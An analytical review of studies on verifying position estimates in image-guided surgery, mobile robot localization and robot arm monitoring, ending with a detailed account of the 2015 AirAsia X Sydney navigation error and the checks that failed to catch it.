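This visual check of internal consistency is weaker than it looks, because the person compares the result with the same X-ray that the program used to compute it. The check can catch a search that got stuck on a poor match, but it has trouble with errors that hardly change the image, most obviously errors in depth, since an X-ray contains no explicit depth information. Suppose the X-ray source is 1,000 mm from the detector and the pelvis is 700 mm from the source. If the registration puts the pelvis 5 mm too far to the left, the outline on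 the detector is off by about 7 mm. If it puts the pelvis 5 mm too close to the source, the outline gets slightly bigger, and an edge 100 mm from the centre of the beam moves by about 1 mm. A second X-ray from the side would show the depth error as a sideways shift, but the gaze study describes its task as registration from a single view.

Vertebrae resemble their neighbours, so the spine presents the same look-alike problem as the warehouse aisles. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* notes that nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons have reported operating on the wrong vertebra at least once, and attributes this to the difficulty of telling vertebrae apart on X-rays. Those were surgeons' mistakes, but an outline that fits the neighbouring vertebra well could mislead a surgeon or a registration program.

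### Circles and arrows

The first experiment tested whether a better display would help people judge registrations. In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Cho, Grupp and colleagues showed 12 pelvic X-rays to 22 participants. They simulated registration errors by drawing from an approximation of the positions that remain plausible given the X-ray, so the errors should resemble mistakes a registration program might make and be harder to spot than arbitrary shifts.

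Of the three displays, the neutral one had only the outline. The second added circles around regions where the outline and the bone might not match. The third added arrows from the outline to features of the X-ray that might fit it better.

Participants did better than chance (50%) with all three displays, but not by much. When one threshold separated acceptable from unacceptable registrations for all displays, accuracy was highest with the arrows, at 65.1%. When each display had its own threshold, accuracy was highest with the circles, at 70.4%.

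The second figure is probably a little too favorable, because setting a separate threshold for each display makes it easier to fit chance patterns in a small sample. The results also don't settle which display is best. The arrows had the highest accuracy under the common threshold and the circles under the separate ones, but on the F1 score (which combines the share of positives people find with the share of their positive answers that are right) the order was reversed both times. With 22 people and 12 images, each display has at most 264 judgments, so chance alone could move its accuracy by about 6 percentage points in either direction. The actual uncertainty is larger, because judgments by the same person or of the same image tend to be wrong together.

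### Where people looked

People who miss errors that are visible in the image may be looking in the wrong place. The 2024 study tested this with an eye tracker and the same three displays. Like the 2023 study, it had 22 participants and 12 images, so both may well draw on the same sessions. If they do, they aren't independent evidence.

Cho and colleagues divided each image into square patches and computed how similar the real and simulated X-rays were in each. They gave less similar patches more weight. They then multiplied how often and for how long a participant's gaze rested on each patch by its weight, and added up the results. A high total means the participant gave a lot of attention to the mismatched areas.

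People with higher totals judged the size of the error more accurately. On scales from 0 to 1, the highest number of weighted fixations was associated with an assessment error 0.22 lower than the lowest number (*p* = 0.016). The result for viewing time was nearly identical. How widely people's gaze was spread and how unpredictably it moved between patches were not significantly related to assessment error.

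The circles and arrows drew more gaze to the mismatched areas, but the effect was small. The circles raised the weighted number of fixations by 0.054. Multiplying that by the slope above gives a predicted reduction in assessment error of about 0.01, which nobody would notice in practice. So the displays probably can't reduce error much by directing attention alone.

Another problem is that the weights come from the mismatch between the images, so a larger registration error can raise the weighted total even if the person looks at exactly the same spots. If larger errors are also easier to judge, part of the correlation comes from the images rather than from where people looked. Eye tracking also failed for 12 of the 22 participants, often because they moved or wore glasses, which left a sample of only 10. One reviewer initially leaned toward rejecting the paper, mainly over these exclusions.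 The result is a reasonable basis for a bigger study, but not yet for a device that warns surgeons when they haven't checked a registration carefully enough.

### A robot that moves when you accept

All of this happened at a desk, where a wrong answer had no consequences. People might do better if more were at stake. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Feeling the Stakes* (2025) with volunteers from a university population, whose average age was about 24. Everyone practised in an office on six simulated cases of a procedure in which a needle has to go into one particular vertebra. Then half judged six more cases in the office, and the other half judged six more in a mock operating room, beside a draped dummy and a robot arm with a surgical wire attached. Each time a participant accepted a registration, the robot made an insertion movement in the mock operating room, while in the office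 a message appeared on the screen.

| Average per participant | Mock operating room | Office | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 70% | 0.66 |
| Clicks | 11.0 | 5.5 | 0.022 |
| Rated impact of their decisions (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.006 |
| Rise in workload score since practice | 16.6 | 7.6 | 0.030 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.53 |

People in the mock operating room clicked to show the overlay about twice as often, felt that their decisions mattered more and found the work more demanding, but they were hardly more accurate. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which makes sense because looking at the image twice as often won't help if it doesn't contain enough information to reveal an error.

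However, with nine people in each group, the study couldn't have detected a moderate improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 14 points worse to 20 points better in the mock operating room. The evidence for behavioural differences is also weak. The table shows a selection from 12 comparisons. Four were significant at the 5% level, where you'd expect fewer than one by chance, but none remained significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The team had also excluded three of the 21 recruits because their answers to a question about the setting didn't fit their group. If some of those people were in the mock operating room and didn't find it convincing, excluding them makes the setting look more powerful than it was.

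The study reports a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 77% for the mock operating room. It doesn't define which figure is the share of bad registrations that people rejected and which is the share of good ones that they accepted. If 5% of registrations are bad, about 2% of the accepted ones will still be bad on either reading, so a person's approval cuts the risk by more than half. But people will also reject 23% or 30% of the good registrations, depending on the reading, and I doubt many operating teams would put up with that for long.

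### An AI second opinion

As another kind of help, the group built an AI checker that judges the match itself. They compared the checker alone, people alone, people with the checker's verdict, and people with the verdict plus an explanation. The checker alone was the most accurate.

So if everyone judged the same cases, participants with the checker would have scored higher by agreeing with it every time.

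The accuracy of a person with a checker is a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *o*

where *q* is the share of the checker's verdicts that are correct, *a* is how often the person goes along with a correct verdict and *o* is how often they overrule a wrong one. Someone who always agrees has an *a* of 1 and an *o* of 0, and scores exactly *q*. Anyone who scores less than that has thrown out more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If a checker is right 80% of the time, for example, a person can beat it only by overruling wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate of correct ones (0.8/0.2 = 4).

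Telling a good registration from a bad one is hard. Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. When the two disagree, the checker is right in about 73% of cases. The person should therefore overrule it only with an unusually good reason, which a single flat image rarely provides. But if people mostly defer to the checker, their approval adds little protection against its errors, even though it looks like a second safeguard.

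Participants found the work significantly less demanding with the checker than without it. They reported understanding its verdicts better when they saw an explanation, but the explanations made no significant difference to their trust or workload.

The researchers report that people with the checker had better sensitivity and specificity than "standalone approaches". This is puzzling because accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so if people with the checker beat the checker alone on both, over the same cases, they must also beat it on accuracy. Either the improvement is mainly over people working alone, or the checker's accuracy comes from a different mix of cases.

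### Surgeons, real errors and feedback

The gaze study recruited people with a background in medical imaging or image processing, and the mock operating room study used university volunteers. Surgeons might do better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* offers some support for this, describing a 2026 dermatology experiment with clinicians and lay people. The lay people tended to defer to the AI, and explanations from a language model made them more confident even when the AI was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better.

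Medical training doesn't fully protect people from relying too much on an AI. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI's help, and explanations in words led them to trust it too much. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match the advice, for example when the AI was right but much of its explanation was wrong. But in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, factory workers and radiologists were given heatmaps that highlight the suspicious part of an image. A heatmap lets people check the AI's verdict against what they can see. That could work for a registration that is off to one side, but probably not for one that is off in depth, where the error is hardly visible.

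Unlike the participants, surgeons can also take another X-ray from a different angle, or touch a landmark and estimate the target registration error (TRE) there directly. The experiments measure how well people judge a picture, so they probably understate what a surgical team could find out if it had doubts. They don't show how often a team would have doubts.

The simulated errors could bias the results in either direction. Real failures may include gross errors that anybody would notice, as well as errors that nobody thought to simulate. Even the "correct" answers are somewhat uncertain, because each simulated error is an offset from an estimated reference position. *ConRef* (2026), which audits the reference positions in public collections of X-rays and CT scans, notes that these positions must be substantially more accurate than whatever is being tested against them. If the limit for an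 acceptable registration were 2 mm, a reference that is off by 1 mm could make a true error of 2.5 mm appear to be 1.5 mm. A participant who correctly rejected that registration would be marked wrong.

Finally, participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In the mock operating room, the robot followed the same kind of predefined path whether the accepted registration was good or bad. Nobody saw the wire go into the wrong place because of their decision, so we can't tell from the experiments how much people would improve if they did.

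## Mobile robots that do not know they are lost

A mobile robot updates its position estimate several times a second and drives on every update, so nobody can approve each estimate the way a surgeon can study a registration for a minute before cutting. The checks have to run automatically, and they can't rely on the robot's own confidence, because a lost robot often has a precise but wrong estimate of its position.

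### How a robot estimates its position

Localization is a robot's estimate of its own position and heading on a map. A common method is the particle filter, which keeps hundreds or thousands of guesses ("particles") instead of one. Zou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable-loc*, divide it into four steps:

1. The filter scatters guesses over the map. Each guess is a position and a heading.
2. When the robot moves, the filter moves every guess by the distance and turn that the wheels report, plus a small random error because wheels slip.
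3. When a laser scan arrives, the filter uses the map to predict what the scanner would measure from each guess. The closer the prediction is to the real scan, the more weight the guess gets.
4. The filter draws a new set of guesses at random, in proportion to the weights. Good guesses get copied and poor ones disappear.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat for as long as the robot runs.

Suppose one laser beam measures 4.6 m to the nearest obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. From one guessed position, the distance on the map is exactly 4.6 m. From another, it is 4.0 m, three standard deviations from the measurement. If the errors are normally distributed, the second guess gets exp(−3²/2) ≈ 0.011 times the weight of the first, so the next draw will probably eliminate it.

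However, the weights are only relative because the filter divides them by their total. If all the guesses are wrong, the least bad ones still get most of the weight, and after a few rounds these guesses form a tight cluster in the wrong place. The cluster shows only that the surviving guesses agree with each other, though people usually read it as a sign of confidence.

Random draws can also produce certainty without any evidence. Suppose 1,000 guesses are split evenly between two identical aisles. Every scan fits both aisles equally well, but the next draw might put 512 guesses in one and 488 in the other, and the draw after that starts from the new split. At ten independent draws per second, one aisle will have no guesses left after a little over two minutes on average. Better ways of drawing slow this down, but the scans still contain nothing that favours the remaining aisle.

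Zou and colleagues describe a related problem on wide streets with only trees and flat facades, where the particle filter's guesses tend to gather in the wrong region. Many systems then make things worse by switching to direct scan matching, which is more precise but only searches near the assumed position. Their system monitors the uncertainty of its estimates and can switch back to the particle filter. It was accurate to about 3 m on more than 30 km of street scenes. They also note that there is little research on detecting localization failures with laser scanners.

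### The kidnapped robot

In the "kidnapped robot" problem, someone moves a robot to a new place without giving it any data about the move. This rarely happens in a warehouse, but it's a useful test because the robot starts with high confidence in a wrong estimate of its position. Recovering can be harder than starting with no estimate, since the robot first has to reject the old one.

Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011) report the classic experiments in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, a 1999 article reposted online in 2011. Their method, Markov localization, follows the same logic as a particle filter but divides the map into small cells and keeps, for each cell, the probability that the robot is there. They call the set of probabilities the robot's belief.

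Fox and colleagues used the method in two museum guide robots, Rhino in Bonn and Minerva in Washington. Visitors, who were not on the map, crowded around the robots and blocked the lasers. At busy times, more than half of the readings were wrong for long periods. They therefore tried two ways of discarding bad readings. An "entropy filter" kept only readings that confirmed the current belief. A "distance filter" discarded a reading only if it was almost certainly shorter than expected from the map, since a person in front of a wall makes the measured distance shorter.

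They compared the filters on almost five hours of recordings from the crowded museum in Bonn. They then simulated kidnappings by changing the robot's position in the data at random moments, turning it about 180 degrees and shifting it, typically by up to a metre.

| Busy museum | No filter | Entropy filter | Distance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, normal operation | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
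| Time lost, with kidnappings | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |
| Average time to recover | 269 s | 1,310 s | 235 s |

The entropy filter discarded surprising readings, which protected the robot's belief about its position from the crowd while that belief was right. After a kidnapping, the surprising readings were the correct ones, and the robot needed about 22 minutes to recover with the filter, compared with four and a half without a filter. Recovery with the entropy filter took even longer in recordings from the closed museum, almost half an hour, so the crowd wasn't the cause of the delay.

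The distance filter did well in both situations because it discards only readings that are too short, which is the type of error that people cause. A robot in the wrong place also gets readings that are too long, and the filter keeps those.

The "true" path in these experiments was an average of the methods' own estimates, which the researchers checked by eye. This matters little when comparing 73% with 8%, though it would be a problem for comparing 1.1% with 1.2%. A lunar lander later crashed after its software rejected a correct altitude reading for a similar reason.

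### A test for surprise

Since the weights in a particle filter are only relative, the robot needs a separate measure of whether its best guess fits the scan at all. The basic one is

*d*² = (measured − expected)² / variance

where the variance is how much the difference should vary if the position is right. Fox and colleagues model the reading from a known wall as normally distributed around the distance on the map. In that case *d*² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and it stays below 3.84 in 95% of readings.

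With an expected range of 4.0 m, a measured range of 4.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, *d*² is 0.36/0.04 = 9. This is well above 3.84, so the test raises an alarm.

The variance has to include both the position uncertainty and the laser noise. If the robot's position along the beam is uncertain by another 0.3 m, the variance grows from 0.04 to 0.13 and *d*² falls to 2.8, which passes. The test therefore raises too many alarms when the robot underestimates its position uncertainty, and almost none when that uncertainty is very large.

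A 95% limit also rejects 5% of readings when nothing is wrong. At ten tests per second, that is a false alarm about every two seconds. Even a limit of 9 would give one about every 37 seconds. Combining readings works better than raising the limit. Suppose ten independent beams each read 0.3 m too long. Each has a *d*² of 2.25 and passes on its own, but their sum of 22.5 exceeds 18.3, the 95% limit for ten readings.

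An alarm means that at least one of the reading, the position and the map is wrong, but it doesn't show which. A reading of 3.4 m would give the same *d*² of 9 as the reading of 4.6 m, but a passer-by can explain only the shorter one. The distance filter would discard 3.4 m and keep 4.6 m, which is what a lost robot needs.

If the robot is in aisle 4 but its estimate places it in aisle 3, its position is wrong by 3 m, yet the test still passes. The aisles look identical, and in each of them the end wall should be 4.0 m ahead. The laser measures 4.1 m, which gives a *d*² of 0.25. The tests on all the other beams pass too.

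More readings don't help, because they match both aisles equally well. Similarly, the surgical residual stays small when all of a patient's markers have moved together. That residual comes from the same data as the registration, whereas the robot can test its estimate against a scan that wasn't used to make it. But even a new scan doesn't help if the robot would get the same readings in either aisle. The robot needs something that differs between the aisles, such as a doorway or a code on the floor.

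### CorAl: two scans, apart and together

Many robots also track their movement by lining up each new laser scan with an earlier one. If the scans are misaligned, the error carries over into the robot's position estimate. Adolfsson, Magnusson and colleagues (2021) developed a check for this step called *CorAl*, short for "Correctly Aligned?".

A laser scan is a cloud of points. For each point, CorAl takes all neighbours within a small radius (0.3 m in the main test) and measures how disordered they are by their differential entropy. Apart from a constant, this is ½ ln(det Σ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the neighbours' positions and its determinant grows with the volume they spread over. CorAl computes the average entropy for the scans separately and then combined. The average changes little if the scans are well aligned, but rises if they aren't, because misalignment blurs the combined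 cloud.

For example, suppose the points on a wall scatter by 1 cm around its surface. If two scans are correctly aligned, their combined points still scatter by 1 cm. If one scan is 10 cm too far forward, the points form two sheets, each 5 cm from the middle. The variance across the wall then rises from 1 to 1² + 5² = 26 cm², and the entropy rises by ½ ln 26, or about 1.6. In a bush where the points already scatter by 12 cm, the same error raises the variance only from 144 to 169 cm² and the entropy by about 0.08.

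The bush also shows why CorAl analyzes the scans separately. Its points are disordered even in a single scan, so a check that used only the combined entropy could misclassify a correctly aligned bush as a misaligned wall.

Adolfsson and colleagues tested CorAl on a public set of scans from indoor, outdoor and woodland sites. Half of the scan pairs were correctly aligned, and the other half were off by 10 cm and about half a degree.

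| Training data | CorAl | Older matching score (NDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Same site | 98% | 78% |
| All sites together | 96% | 75% |
| Other types of site | 83% | 72% |
| Other types of site, woodland tests excluded | 95% | 78% |

The headline result is 95% in "previously unseen environments", compared with 50% for guessing, but it excludes the woodland. None of the methods worked well there after training only indoors.

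On a forklift in a real warehouse, CorAl got 96% right and the older score got 99%. The researchers blame vibration, which left small errors in the scans they had labelled as correct, even after they removed 40 of 484 scans with visible errors. CorAl is sensitive enough to react to these small errors, which is useful only to someone who wants to detect them.

A second study, *CorAl* (Adolfsson, Castellano-Quero and colleagues, 2022), adapted the method to radar on cars in city traffic. On consecutive scans, its accuracy was 91% for errors of 0.3 m, 97% for 0.5 m and 99% for 0.7 m, compared with 66%, 89% and 97% for the best competing measure. With scans 5 m apart, its accuracy for an error of 0.6 m was 87%, and with scans more than 7 m apart the competing measure did better, because the same wall looks different in radar scans taken from different places.

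CorAl is therefore a good check for small alignment errors between neighbouring scans. Both studies leave out large errors. According to the second, older measures can generally detect indoor errors above 0.4 m easily, but this assumes that the wrong place looks different from the right one. If a robot in aisle 4 aligns its scan with a stored scan of an identical aisle 3, the combined picture will still be crisp.

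### The Queensland monitor: rejecting doubtful positions

Some robots use a camera instead of a laser and look up the most similar image from an earlier drive, a method called visual place recognition. It always returns a position, even if the best match is poor.

Claxton, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, a study from the Queensland University of Technology, added an integrity monitor that accepts or rejects each match. The monitor is a small neural network. Its inputs are statistics on four lists of numbers:

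- how different the current image is from every stored image
- the features of the current image
- the features of the best match
- the difference between those two sets of features

The monitor calculates 48 statistics for each list, or 192 in total, and uses them to predict whether the match is within 0.5 m of the true position indoors or 1 m outdoors. It has no extra sensor, so it is closer to an internal consistency check than to an independent one. However, it was trained using laser-based positions that showed which matches were right.

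The team drove a wheeled robot through an office and across a campus. In each mission, the robot had to travel 5, 10, 25 or 50 m and stop within 0.5 m of the goal, using only accepted matches to decide when it had arrived. With the monitor, the average error at the goal fell from 9.8 to 3.1 m, and the share of completed missions rose from 41% to 55%.

The robot and its surroundings were real, but the team must have replayed missions on recordings. The percentages imply 800 missions for each place-recognition program, or about 18 km of driving, and the team recorded only about 1.5 km. Replaying is a fair way to compare monitors on the same images. However, the robot used its laser to help it follow the reference route, so the test leaves out the sideways errors that a robot would make on its own.

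Even with the monitor, 45% of the missions failed. There are several reasons.

A single bad match can end a mission too early. The robot processed ten images per second at about 0.5 m/s, so a 25 m mission involves roughly 500 matches. If one in 1,000 matches passed the monitor and wrongly placed the robot beyond the goal, and these errors were independent, about 39% of missions would end too early. The largest errors were around 50 m with or without the monitor.

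Rejecting good matches also causes failures. The robot stops at the first accepted match that places it within 10 cm of the goal or past it. To succeed, it must get such a match before it is 50 cm past the goal, which leaves about 1.2 seconds, or 12 images. If the monitor rejects all 12, the robot drives on. Consecutive images look alike, so the monitor may well reject them all for the same reason.

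The monitor and the task also have different tolerances. Outdoors, the monitor should accept a match that is off by 0.8 m, but a robot that stops 0.8 m from its goal has failed.

Comparing the monitor with simpler checks shows that a cautious check can reject many good matches. Claxton and colleagues also tried fixed limits on how different the two images could be. They set a strict limit to let through as few bad matches as the monitor did in training, and a loose one to keep as many good matches as the monitor did.

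| Missions completed | No check | Monitor | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM | 34.4% | 50.9% | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| NetVLAD | 31.0% | 47.1% | 39.4% | 24.5% |
| SALAD | 59.0% | 67.4% | 69.6% | 31.6% |

The rows show three place-recognition programs. The strict limit was worse than no check with all three. With SALAD, the most accurate program, the loose limit slightly beat the neural network. Switching from NetVLAD to SALAD without any check helped more than adding the monitor to NetVLAD.

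A rejected match does less harm if the robot has another way to estimate its position. In a second experiment, the robot took the best accepted match from the last 1.5 m and added the distance its wheels had travelled since. This lowered the average position error from 2.0 to 0.5 m. The method wouldn't work for long without a new match, because wheel errors accumulate, but it would easily cover the 12 images around a goal.

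### Choosing moves that settle the question

None of these checks can tell apart two aisles that look the same from where the robot is. The warehouse planner by Katter and colleagues deals with this by listing every plausible position and choosing moves that shorten the list.

Their smallest example has two positions, *p* and *q*. Action *r* takes the robot to *p* from either one, so its position afterwards is certain even though its starting position remains unknown. Action *s* leaves the robot where it is but produces different observations at *p* and *q*, which reveals its position. In the warehouse, *r* could be driving forward from one of two bays that open onto the same intersection, and *s* could be a turn that shows a junction from one place and a passage from the other.

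In practice, plans often both merge the robot's possible positions and tell them apart. In one simulated case, the robot could be in any of six aisles, and the plan began with driving forward, turning left and driving forward again. From the westernmost aisle, the last move would run into a wall and end at the same intersection as it would from the next aisle, so the six possible positions became five. The robot then found its path blocked, which left only one.

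The simulated warehouse measured 36 by 56 m and had 1,276 combinations of zone and heading. The robot reached its goal in all eleven navigation trials. In five of them it used its normal laser localizer, which removed 45 possibilities from the lists. Merging positions and observing junctions, passages or blocked paths, the planner's own two mechanisms, removed none. In the other six trials the researchers switched off the localizer's updates, and merging removed two possibilities while observations removed twelve. So the planner can work out where the robot is by itself, but the trials don't show that a robot with a working localizer needs it. The planner's moves may still have helped by giving the localizer new views.

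The layout of the building matters a lot. In one version of the warehouse, a wall replaced a single doorway. Every combination of zone and heading then had at least one twin that the robot could not tell apart from it by any sequence of moves. For 828 of these pairs, there was also no sequence that would end in the same zone and heading from both starting points. With the doorway, the robot could resolve every pair. A few distinctive signs would probably give the same benefit, provided that the robot can detect them.

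Besides keeping the true position on the list, the robot must end each move where the model predicts and observe what the model predicts. Katter and colleagues tested how often these assumptions hold:

- When they restarted the localizer at known positions, its first report left out the true zone or heading in 30 of 483 cases, or 6%.
- With the robot facing exactly along an aisle or corridor, the observations matched the model in all 124 tested combinations of place and heading. When they allowed heading errors of up to 2°, only 72 matched at every tested position. At 9°, close to the largest error with which the robot had stopped, none did.
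- At the places where moves normally end, the agreement was much better, with 2,997 of 3,198 cases matching throughout.
- When they removed the unreliable predictions from the model, even a planner that could adapt to each observation solved only 66 of 158 problems. With the full model it had solved all of them.

The second and third results are easy to reconcile, because a robot that stops near the middle of an aisle has a clearer view than one near a shelf. But the last result suggests that many of the plans need at least one observation that could mislead a robot standing slightly crooked.

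### Robot arms and moved cameras

Robot arms increasingly run on learned policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many of these policies have no explicit map or coordinate system to check. Their frame of reference is in the training data, which links each part of the image to a place the arm can reach. If somebody bumps the camera, those links are no longer correct.

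*AnyCamVLA* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reports that in *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 robustness test, success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera changed. It attributes the problem to policies that work directly on flat images without information about where the camera is, and so adapt too closely to the views they trained on.

Training with several camera positions helps, but not enough for every task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with camera positions not used in training. On a task with a headphone stand, a policy with ordinary multi-camera training succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. Also training the policy to choose consistent actions across views raised this to 14. With this added training, the policy succeeded in all 30 attempts on a task with a laptop lid. The lid is large and its hinge guides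 the movement, whereas the headphones need precise alignment in depth, which is hard to judge from an unfamiliar angle.

A runtime monitor could stop the arm when something goes wrong, but many monitors need visible evidence first. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that watches the camera images and reports the current phase of the task, any failure and whether the task is complete. It can detect a missed grasp or a dropped object only after it has happened, which is often early enough to try again. A system that used the monitor completed 39 of 40 simulated sorting trials and 35 of 40 real packing trials, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. Recognizing failures needed more examples than recognizing phases. Average precision for failures (a measure of how many of the monitor's failure reports are right across all thresholds) rose from 46% with 52 labelled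 recordings to 72% with 100.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress. Inconsistency can appear in the policy's planned movements before the arm carries them out, so a warning may come in time, but stalled progress shows only once the task is already going badly.

The clearest example of a check before the action is by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*. One part of their monitor judges the current image. Another takes the movements that the policy proposes, predicts a compact description of what the camera will see afterwards, and scores it for signs of failure before the arm moves. Averaged over four simulated settings:

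| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | First alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.78 | 49% of the way through |
| Proposed movements | 0.79 | 46% |
| Alarm from either | 0.80 | 40% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. A missed failure counts as an alarm at the very end of the run. In one setting, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the researchers swapped in movements from another run of the same task, which shows that the predictions use the proposed movements. But looking ahead improved the averages only slightly over looking at the current image.

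On three tasks with a real robot, the combined monitor's balanced accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.90, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for Agia's consistency monitor on the same recordings. The combined monitor's prediction step took only about 14 milliseconds. The alarms didn't stop the robot in these trials, so the results show how well the monitor predicts failures but not how many it would have prevented.

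Liu and colleagues' main experiments don't include a moved camera, which could be a hard case for this type of monitor. The monitor learns from the same camera views as the policy, so moving the camera may disturb both. It might then raise an alarm at everything, or predict a successful grasp where there is nothing to hold.

It would probably be easier to check the camera directly before the task begins. If the camera has turned by 2°, objects 1 m away appear about 35 mm from where they should be, which is enough to make the robot miss a small one. The robot can calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles, so it could move the gripper to a few known points at different distances and compare where it appears in the image with where it would appear if the camera hadn't moved. This is much like touching a landmark with a surgical probe, and it doesn't depend on the policy's interpretation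 of the scene. The robot would have to repeat the check to detect a bump to the camera halfway through the task. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) instead tracks the camera's position relative to the robot as it works, and shows an arm operating while a person carries the camera around.

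## Aircraft and a Moon lander: which source is wrong?

When a robot's laser reading contradicts its estimated position, a chi-squared test can raise an alarm but can't show which of the two is wrong. Pilots and spacecraft engineers have the same problem. It contributed to a wrong turn over Sydney in 2015, false terrain warnings on flights near war zones since 2023, and the crash of a Moon lander in 2023. The systems in these cases were conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, rather than AI.

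### A missing zero at gate 54

On 10 March 2015, an AirAsia X Airbus A330 was about to leave Sydney for Kuala Lumpur with 212 passengers. To set the navigation system's starting position, the captain read the coordinates off a sign outside the cockpit window and typed them in, but he left a zero out of the longitude. He entered 01519.8 (15° 19.8′ east) instead of 15109.8 (151° 9.8′ east), which gave a position near Cape Town, about 11,000 km away. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016).

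The system needs a starting position because it uses inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure every change in the aircraft's speed, and gyroscopes measure every rotation. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, adds up the velocity to get the distance and direction travelled, and adds the result to the starting position. This requires no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But small measurement errors accumulate, and an error in the starting position lasts for the whole flight. While the aircraft is parked, the gyroscopes can sense the Earth's rotation, which reveals true north and the latitude. It doesn't reveal the longitude, which is the coordinate the captain got wrong, because the rotation is the same at every longitude.

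The crew and the aircraft had at least seven chances to catch it before take-off:

| Check | Why it didn't stop the flight |
|---|---|
| The system compares the typed position with its last recorded one | It probably displayed a prompt to realign, but the captain believed some aircraft ask for alignment twice |
| The first officer reviews the typed entries | He missed the error in a routine check that rarely turns one up |
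| The pilots compare the main headings with the standby compass | They said "check" without reading out the numbers, and the map displays were in modes that didn't show a heading on both sides |
| The pilots compare the route's length and fuel with the paper flight plan | They matched, because neither depended on where the aircraft was |
| The pilots look at the GPS status | It was normal, probably because the system hadn't yet rejected the GPS position |
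| The pilots compare the three inertial units with the flight computer | All three units had the same wrong starting position |
| The pilots look for the airport on the map display | The crew either skipped this or used a mode or range that hid the problem |

The flight plan comparison couldn't have caught the error even if the pilots had done it perfectly, because it tested whether they had loaded the right route, and they had. The comparison of the inertial units probably couldn't have caught it either. The A330 has three units with separate sensors, which protects against one of them breaking, but the captain's entry went to all three.

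The standby compass was the best independent check in the cockpit. It responds directly to the Earth's magnetic field. The main displays take the true heading from the inertial units and correct it for the local difference between true and magnetic north. That difference is 12.6° east in Sydney and 23.6° west at the position the captain typed, so the correction was off by about 36°, close to the 38° error recorded on the runway. But the standby compass is small and sits away from the main displays, and pilots rarely use it except as a check.

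Both pilots also heard a chime around engine start and two more while waiting to take off. A chime usually comes with a written caution, but neither pilot recalled seeing one, so they carried on. The aircraft's records list failed GPS integrity checks 14 and 9 minutes before take-off, and the ATSB thinks a message probably did appear. The captain took the lack of a message as a sign that the systems were working. Airbus designs its cockpits to show pilots only what needs their attention, which reduces nuisance alerts but also leads pilots to assume that a blank display means nothing is wrong.

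### How the correct position lost

The aircraft's GPS receivers could have corrected the error, but on this A330 the GPS position reached the flight computer only through the inertial units. The system was designed to discard the GPS position and keep the inertial one if the two differed greatly, and it did so after some minutes at the gate and on the taxiway.

Take-off gave the flight computer another chance to correct its position. When the pilots apply take-off thrust without a valid GPS position, the computer normally resets its position to the stored coordinates of the runway, which would have fixed a small error. Airbus told the investigators that this error was too large for the computer to correct in the time available.

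As the nose lifted, an automated voice called "terrain, terrain". The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's calculated position with a database, and it is less sensitive along known departure paths. Because the calculated position was wrong, the system probably couldn't allow for the departure. The captain could see that there was nothing ahead and correctly told the first officer to ignore the warning, but the ATSB thinks it distracted both pilots from what happened next.

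The departure route required a right turn, from the runway heading of 155° to about 170°. The displays showed a heading of 193° on the runway, so the autopilot turned left 23° to bring the displayed heading to 170°. The real heading became 132°, which took the aircraft across the departure path of the parallel runway. An air traffic controller noticed the turn on radar and held another aircraft on that runway.

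To find out which source was wrong, the controller then told the crew to turn to a displayed heading of 220° and asked what the standby compass showed. It showed 180°, the same as the radar. The compass and the radar work independently of the inertial units and of each other, so their agreement was strong evidence against the main displays. The controller could also use the 40° difference as an offset when guiding the aircraft away from other traffic.

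The crew made things worse when they tried to diagnose the problem. A recent training exercise had covered blocked airspeed sensors, and the first officer suspected a similar fault. He switched off two of the three units, which also supply the air data. This disconnected the autopilot and removed most of the captain's flight information. By then the clouds over Sydney were too low for a visual approach, so controllers guided the flight to Melbourne, where it landed nearly two hours after take-off. Nobody was hurt, and engineers found no faults in the equipment.

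Since 2013, Airbus had offered a software upgrade that takes the starting position from GPS, or compares a typed position with GPS and rejects it if the two don't match. Airbus recommended the upgrade but didn't make it mandatory, and in 2016 only about 46% of the 515 affected aircraft had it. Airbus also gave crews a free remedy, which was to adjust the stored airport coordinates with the up and down keys instead of typing the whole position. A crew using the keys would notice if they were moving the longitude by 136°.

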